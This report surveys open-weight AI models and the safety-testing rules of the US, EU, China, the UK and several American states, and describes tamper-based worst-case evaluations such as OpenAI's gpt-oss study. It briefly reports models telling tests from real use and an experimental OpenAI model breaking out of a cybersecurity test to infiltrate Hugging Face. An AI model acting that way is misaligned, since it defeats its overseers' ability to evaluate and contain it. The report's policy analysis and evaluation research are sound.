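# Open-Weight AI Models and International Safety Testing

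## What open-weight models are and what safety testing assumes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a person who has them and a large enough computer can run the model without further help from its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through a service, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, is open-weight, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is closed.

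Governments and developers test frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, for abilities that could do serious harm. These tests are useful largely because the developer can respond to a bad result by repairing the model, holding it back or withdrawing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the usual protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor how people use the model and undo a release. A developer who publishes weights gives up most of that control. The framework was written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights.

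### Weights, licences and derivatives

People often call open-weight models "open source". Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes the phrase as imprecise shorthand, because the developers seldom publish their training data or code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science and software, "open source" means anyone can inspect the code, data and methods and improve on them. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of openness, from a model its developer uses privately to one whose weights, data and code carry no conditions. Some closed models sit partway along this scale, because their developers let customers adapt them through an API.

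Developers usually release weights under a licence. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, with two conditions for large firms. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and a product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. A licence can also forbid harmful uses, but a developer can do little to enforce the ban once others have downloaded the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited this.

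Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, and it takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. It produces a derivative, a term that also covers compressed and merged versions of published weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding platform, built its coding model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. On Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform, where people download weights, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report. The platform hosts roughly three million public models. In its summer figures, reported in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 1.5 per cent of the repositories accounted for 99.2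 per cent of downloads. A testing agency could therefore cover most ordinary use by examining a small share of the models, although one determined user could still do harm with a little-used derivative.

As of late 2026, Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models. These companies include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, which makes the GLM series. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models on the October capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), with 46 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The French company Mistral has published a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights). In the United States, Nvidia releases its Nemotron models, Meta has published its Llama series, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Amazon has now released its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon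 unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. But most of the models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that they had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular hardware, according to 腾讯科技.

Estimates of how widely people use these models depend on the measure. In the week to 3 December 2026, Chinese developers' models accounted for 73 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, and American developers' models for 19 per cent. But American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter, according to a Lowy Institute analysis that UA.News also cites. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build software and compare prices, so its figures are a poor measure of use by the general public.

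### The test as a sequence

In the simplest testing regime, a developer submits a model to an agency before releasing it. The agency may be an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK's AISI or the US CAISI. It measures the model's dangerous capabilities, such as how well it finds and exploits software flaws or how much it could help a novice make a biological weapon. It also tests the model's safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse, and place others around the weights, such as a filter that screens incoming requests. The agency then compares its results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stricter rules apply. Depending on the result, the developer releases the model, changes it first, delays the release,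 or cancels it.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Such tests have weaknesses even when the developer keeps full control of the model. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a tester may miss a dangerous capability.

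Tse and colleagues adapt the possible outcomes to open release. If a model's risk is acceptable, including the risk from versions that others have stripped of safeguards, the developer releases the full weights. If the risk is tolerable, the developer restricts access or opens it in stages. If the model crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer suspends the release. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3: vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct, but it shows that a company can test a model before releasing its weights.

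The law determines how much force the sequence has. In voluntary testing, the developer chooses whether to submit a model and what to do about the result. Under mandatory testing, the developer must submit the model, or test it and report the findings, but the law may still allow release after a bad result. Under licensing, nobody may release a model without the agency's permission, as with new medicines in most countries. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

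### Four assumptions behind the sequence

All three arrangements take four things for granted:

1. The agency can identify and reach the developer.
2. People use the same model that the agency tested.
3. The developer can reverse the release.
4. The law reaches whoever runs the model.

Claude Opus 5.5 meets these conditions fairly well. Kimi K3.1 Pro met some of them until early November 2026, when Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face.

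**Reaching the developer.** Nobody can lawfully offer Claude Opus 5.5 without Anthropic's consent, so an agency knows whom to ask for access and whom to hold responsible. Moonshot is as easy to identify, although an agency outside China has less power over it. Downloads make a bigger difference, because anyone who trains the model further also becomes a developer, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. A group that fine-tunes Moonshot's newer model and uploads the result may be publicly identified only by a user name, and may never have heard of the agency.

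**Testing what people use.** With a closed model, the tester can examine the product customers will use, including the developer's standing instructions and monitoring, though the match is imperfect. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its low effort setting and 58 on its highest, so a test at the wrong setting would greatly understate the model's performance. Tse and colleagues write that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its guardrails. Still, the company decides which settings and kinds of fine-tuning to offer, and it can give the tester the same ones.

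Moonshot has no such control over copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing it. On Moonshot's internal set of hard security problems, the published model solves 81 per cent, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5 per cent, Metro Libre reports. The 81 per cent figure no longer applies once somebody trains the published model further on hacking data. How much effort such a change takes depends on the model's tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is to remove a safeguard from weights one holds. Safeguards outside the weights are not included in the file. The Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when Mistral released Large 4, it warned buyers that the protections on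 its own API do not carry over and that anyone who hosts the model must supply new ones.

**Reversing the release.** If Anthropic discovers a fault, it can correct the model for every customer at once or switch it off. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. Moonshot had similar control over Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days. It opened the model through its API on 23 October and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). During that time, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private if a test had gone badly. Hugging Face could now delete its copy, which would deter many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues explain that a motivated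 person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but publication cannot be undone. Publishing by mistake is therefore more serious than waiting some months unnecessarily. Theft could also put a closed model's weights permanently beyond the developer's control, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

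Regulators may find it hard to reach whoever runs an open-weight model. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 in any country depend on a company that is subject to American courts and can close their accounts, but anyone with the necessary hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro anywhere. Uren notes that use on private infrastructure does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records, so a regulator may not know about it, and the operator may live under a government that does not object.

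Hardware limits who can run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at a standard precision and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which is too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. Most of its operators are therefore organisations that own or rent servers, and these are easier to find than individuals. Small models run on ordinary computers and make up most downloads, so their operators are harder to find, but they are also the least likely to cross a capability threshold.

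### What open release is good for

Developers and users have substantial reasons to accept this loss of control. Outside researchers with the weights can check a developer's claims, and some safety research, such as the study of a model's inner workings, needs access that an API does not give. An organisation can run the model on its own premises and keep sensitive data there. Open weights also help competition. According to the congressional report that Uren discusses, American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text through an API. Defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models that they control. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face, the platform first tried commercial American models to investigate the attack. Hall writes that their safety restrictions blocked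 the analysis of some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues accept that such benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. With frontier models, the access that lets a researcher or a defender do more also removes the developer's power to correct a mistake.

### Three questions to keep apart

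Testing open-weight models is more tractable than stopping or containing them, though arguments about these models often treat all three as one problem. An evaluator who has the weights can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than an outsider can examine a closed one. The evaluator can also run a worst-case test, which measures what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. The hard part is knowing whether the evaluator has tried as hard and as cleverly as a real adversary would.

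A failed test can stop a release only if the result arrives before the upload and somebody is able and willing to act on it. Z.AI chose to wait for its evaluations. Another developer could see the same results and publish anyway, perhaps arguing that the marginal risk is small, meaning that the release adds little to what existing models and tools already make possible. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, makes a related argument against national controls, that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. His argument is weaker against a rule that all the main developers' governments apply than against one that binds a single country's companies.

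Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but hosting platforms can remove dangerous derivatives, companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run them, and defenders can repair the systems that the model might attack. Even a test that comes too late to stop the release can help defenders decide which repairs to make first.

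## How current testing rules treat open-weight models

None of the main testing regimes in force in December 2026 requires developers to seek permission before publishing a model's weights. The United States invites developers to submit their most advanced closed models for review and, according to most press accounts, excludes open ones. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to test them, whether or not the weights are open. China examines services that companies offer to the Chinese public, so its rules apply more clearly to a chatbot than to the weights behind it.

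### United States: a voluntary review

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump set up a broader arrangement through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

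Developers who choose to take part can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If so, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order places the 30 days before this trusted-partner stage, although news reports usually describe them as running up to public release. The order therefore assumes a staged release. A developer of an open-weight model could fit this process by adding a trusted-partner stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but not by uploading the model straight after training.

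The order gives officials no new power to act on a bad result. Section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger lay in helping novices with biological weapons might never qualify. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that puts it into practice does.

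Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but declined to publish it. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on several people briefed by officials or attendees. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. That would help with open-weight models too, since a test of an early version is weak evidence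 about the file that people eventually download. But the access limits and logs only make sense while a single company holds the weights.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever changed a release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

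Some companies doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Industry representatives see a risk in releasing a model without it, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news report that draws on American media. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a complaint about the "licensing regime they are concocting". These worries are understandable because the government restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June. Secrecy makes them worse, because developers who have not seen the framework cannot tell whether a planned model falls under it. In *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

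### The exemption for open models

Reporters disagreed about whose open models the framework exempted. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for American companies' models, as did Xinhua. In The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, Bloomberg's sources said that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would escape testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the policy would exempt open models in general.

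The definition that Axios obtained would reconcile all three accounts. If only closed-source models qualify, the framework excludes every open-weight model, wherever its developer is based, and each reporter described part of that result. This is the most likely reading, but all the accounts rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the process can check them against the text.

The exemption makes little difference to Chinese developers, who were unlikely to hand unreleased models to the American government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". US policymakers are debating limits on Chinese models separately, as a matter of market access and government procurement. The exemption most affects American developers that publish weights,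 such as Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, because they might have agreed to a review if officials had asked.

Officials seem to have wanted to encourage these companies. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said at a conference in Las Vegas that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI. He argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption. Critics replied that the exemption could help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the policy to give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". A closed American model may spend a month under review while its open Chinese competitor is released immediately, though a month's delay is a small disadvantage.

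The exemption may have been provisional from the start. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, and Xinhua reported that such models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. On 12 August, WIRED reported a plan to add them. Open models could come under the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

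By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the White House had carried out the plan. The administration could have changed an unpublished framework without announcing it, so the current status of open models is uncertain. Cairncross, who implemented the June order, is leaving, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will replace him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

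If the government does include open models, it will have to decide what "frontier level" means. *Open weights, open questions*, an AI-assisted trade article from ComplexDiscovery, reports that Kimi K3 was about three points behind the strongest closed model on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot published its weights in late July. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A rule that covered only models close to the current leader might have included K3 and missed K3.1 Pro, even if K3.1 Pro was more dangerous. Basing the rule on a fixed level of dangerous capability would avoid this problem. The NSA's benchmark could supply that level, but the threshold is classified, so developers could not know it in advance.

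The White House has since added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September. The signatories agreed to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta and Nvidia can apply these controls to an open-weight model while training it, but they cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

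### The dispute over testing open models

The exemption followed two weeks of public argument about open weights. On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared a three-page industry letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". ComplexDiscovery reports that 25 companies and organisations signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, and that 77 had signed within days. OpenAI and Google joined late, and Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

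The letter asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Its signatories argued that open weights let more companies take part in the AI economy, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers use. They added that closed systems can fail in ways outside reviewers cannot see. They also wanted public investment in shared evaluation frameworks, so they were not opposed to testing itself. Two days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had urged the administration not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs.

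Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never sought a ban and regarded open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He accepted that open weights widen access and competition, but disputed that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

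Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the security argument sound in principle. An attacker can reuse an exploit indefinitely and needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover everything. Once a model can find and exploit weaknesses on its own, publishing its weights removes nearly every technical control on that ability. But the firm notes that public evidence on whether current models can do this is incomplete. It also draws a different lesson from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. The attacking models were closed and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test, while the defenders' commercial models still had theirs. A rule covering only open-weight models would have missed that danger. Amodei's proposal also covers closed models, so the incident is a better argument against singling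 out open models than against testing both kinds.

Each side has a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells hardware for running open-weight models, Meta and Mistral publish them, and several venture capital firms that signed the letter fund start-ups that cannot afford the most expensive APIs. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open alternatives threaten its prices. Critics accuse it of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to burden rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against corporate concentration, says that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held". He also thinks that the leading closed developers are commercially vulnerable because they lack strong protection from competitors. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate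 from September that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months.

A company's business model does not always predict its position. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they make most of their AI revenue from closed models, while Amazon, which has since released an open-weight model, did not sign. These commercial interests also do not show whether a particular model is dangerous, but they are a good reason to follow Mishcon de Reya's recommendation that developers not set the test's threshold by themselves.

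Anthropic responds to the charge of regulatory capture by exempting smaller developers from its draft federal bill on mandatory testing, which it has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. They would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside evaluation. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that grave harm was foreseeable in the near term. Grave harm means more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's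 control.

These limits protect small companies but leave a gap for open-weight models. A developer below both financial thresholds could publish a highly capable model without any test, and a small group could strip the safeguards from a large company's published model at little cost. Lowering the thresholds would close part of the gap, but only by covering the smaller developers that the exemption is meant to protect. The court procedure also has a timing problem, because the order has to come before an open-weight model is uploaded, when the government has only test results to show the court.

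Congress has not adopted this bill or any of its competitors. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reports co-sponsor Lori Trahan's argument that a civilian agency can be "seen and questioned". Other proposals include evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, according to Tam's summary of American requirements, *United States*.

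### European Union: duties that depend on the licence and the risk

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when a developer places them on the European market. Its rules for these models are mandatory and have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

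According to ComplexDiscovery, developers have four basic duties: they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. None of the four duties requires a test for dangerous capabilities, so the exemption mainly reduces paperwork.

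To get even this relief, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses or set limits based on the number of users. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which should qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably does not, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement.

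The Act's testing duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which it has said is under review. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. Their developers must evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

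Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, though it is easy to quantify. A developer who trains a small model on a large one's outputs may gain some of the large model's abilities with far less compute, and so may one who modifies an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Very few of the derivatives on Hugging Face come near that threshold. A group could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute and take on none of these duties.

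Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. The Code bears on open release in several ways:

- Safeguards must withstand attack, including attack by fine-tuning, and the developer must take account of how it plans to release the model.
- Holding back the weights at first, while a limited group uses the model, is one of the suggested ways to reduce risk.
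- Developers must protect the weights from theft until they publish them. This duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

A developer who follows the Code must judge before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is not, reduce the risk or hold the model back. The Commission does not have to approve that judgement, but it can later investigate, carry out its own evaluation, and order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission's strongest power is most useful before publication, when the Commission has the least information.

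The law also applies to developers outside the EU. Posting weights on a public site where Europeans can download them can count as placing the model on the market, and these developers must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from appointing one unless the model poses systemic risk. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is above the compute threshold, Moonshot needs an EU representative and must carry out the same evaluations as Anthropic.

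Collecting a fine from a company with no European office or assets would be much harder. The Commission has more influence over a developer that wants European customers, because it can restrict the developer's sales in Europe. A developer that does not care about those sales could ignore the order or write a licence that excludes Europe. If the licence excludes Europe, the guidelines move the duties to whichever company brings the model into the EU as part of its own product. The Commission can enforce the rules against that company, but the company may lack the training records and expertise to evaluate a model that somebody else built.

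### China: registering the service

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can keep a service off the market by withholding registration. The measures do not cover research or internal use.

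A developer who only uploads weights does not clearly offer a service of this kind. Moonshot and Z.AI also run their own services, so the regulator has probably examined some version of their models, but registration is not approval to publish the weights. A foreign user who downloads the model does not deal with the regulator.

Technical committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, tells companies how to prepare for the assessment. In its February 2024 requirements, the committee focused largely on model output, such as politically forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content, and directed companies to check that a model refuses enough of the questions in a test set. Anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. It also told companies that build a public service on somebody else's model to choose a registered one, which gave developers of open-weight models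 a commercial reason to register. The second version of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, treats open-source models as a source of risk because their flaws can spread to products built on them, but it is guidance and creates no duty to test a model before uploading it.

Foreign governments learn little from this system. Many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville also says Z.AI published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and announced that future findings would go through state databases. An outside agency can make up for some of this secrecy by downloading the weights and testing them itself, but only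 after release.

### The United Kingdom and the American states

The British AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It tests closed models by agreement with their developers and can examine published weights without asking anyone. Mishcon de Reya concludes from a recent AISI evaluation that regulators should care less about whether weights are open than about how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous capabilities.

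California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts. The state does not approve releases, and a developer may never hear about an incident involving a copy that somebody else runs. New York revised its RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, along similar lines. According to Tam, Illinois will add annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its own procedures before publishing the weights, but they cannot inspect what others have done with the weights since.

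### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it covers | Voluntary or required | After a bad result | When the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, by Axios's account | Voluntary | The June order gives no power to block release | Exempt in August 2026; planned inclusion at frontier level unconfirmed |
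| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market; testing duties only for systemic risk | Required | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission can fine, restrict or order withdrawal | Less paperwork under a free licence; no relief for systemic risk |
| China | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Required | Regulator can withhold registration | Covers services built on the model; upload alone not clearly covered |
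| UK AISI | Models that developers submit, and published weights | Voluntary | No power to stop release | Can test without the developer's consent, but only after publication |
| California | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports required | No state approval or refusal of releases | Publishing weights counts as deployment |
| New York | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | No state approval or refusal of releases | Similar to California |
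| Illinois | Frontier developers; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits required | Auditor reports on compliance | Audit can check the developer's procedures, not others' copies |

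## Testing a model that others can modify

An ordinary safety test scores the answers and counts the refusals of a model as its developer released it. For an open-weight model, the result is only a lower bound on the danger, because a modified version may refuse fewer requests or be more capable. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests which only vary the input cannot fully evaluate the realistic risks of open-weight models.

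*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and do better at biology, and the copy scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

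### How the gap grows with size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers a way to measure this error. It defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. Effective capability is what the model will actually do, so a model that knows a dangerous answer but refuses to give it scores low.

Llama 3 models of different sizes had roughly the same effective dangerous capability while their safeguards were in place, because the larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. Removing the safeguards did little damage to the models' knowledge or accuracy, so the larger models were more dangerous without them, and the gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions widened with size. A regulator who relied on ordinary tests would therefore rate small and large models as about equally dangerous, and would underestimate the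 large ones most. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate this gap before training, while they can still choose a smaller model or put more work into safeguards. The trend holds for safeguards that an attacker can easily remove, and more durable safeguards would narrow the gap.

### The steps of a worst-case test

Testers begin a worst-case test by choosing which adversary to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers. Ordinary users rely on bypass tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it (systems that let a model act through tools over many steps). Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power that rival those of the model's original developer.

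Testers need each tier defined in numbers before they can use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing each adversary by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The research institute RAND similarly sorts groups that might steal a model's weights into five tiers. The second tier is one proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions.

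Developers seldom specify precisely what kind of attacker they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that one start-up, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some described no attacker at all. Vague descriptions make test results hard to interpret. A tester who does not know how much time and money the attacker has cannot decide whether to give the model five attempts at a task or a hundred.

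The tiers also affect one another. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. The tester should therefore simulate the most capable group that could plausibly publish a modified version, even if the main worry is novices.

Next, the tester modifies the model as far as the adversary's budget allows. This can mean removing refusals, training the model further in a dangerous field, and giving it better tools. The tester also has to check that these changes have not damaged the model's general abilities, since that damage would make the weights look safer than they are.

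The tester then measures dangerous capability, ideally against the scores of human experts on the same tasks. Most of these tasks are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in a real attack, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Finally, the tester compares the modified model with existing open-weight models to estimate its marginal risk. Comparing it with a closed model whose risk the developer has already judged gives a reference point for a capability threshold.

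### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues ran such a test at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, and who could collect specialised data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so their simulated attacker was better equipped than most real ones.

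Further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology, on specialist data and web browsing, and one for cybersecurity, on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges. In these puzzles, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

For comparison, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold in its safety framework at which a model could, for instance, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

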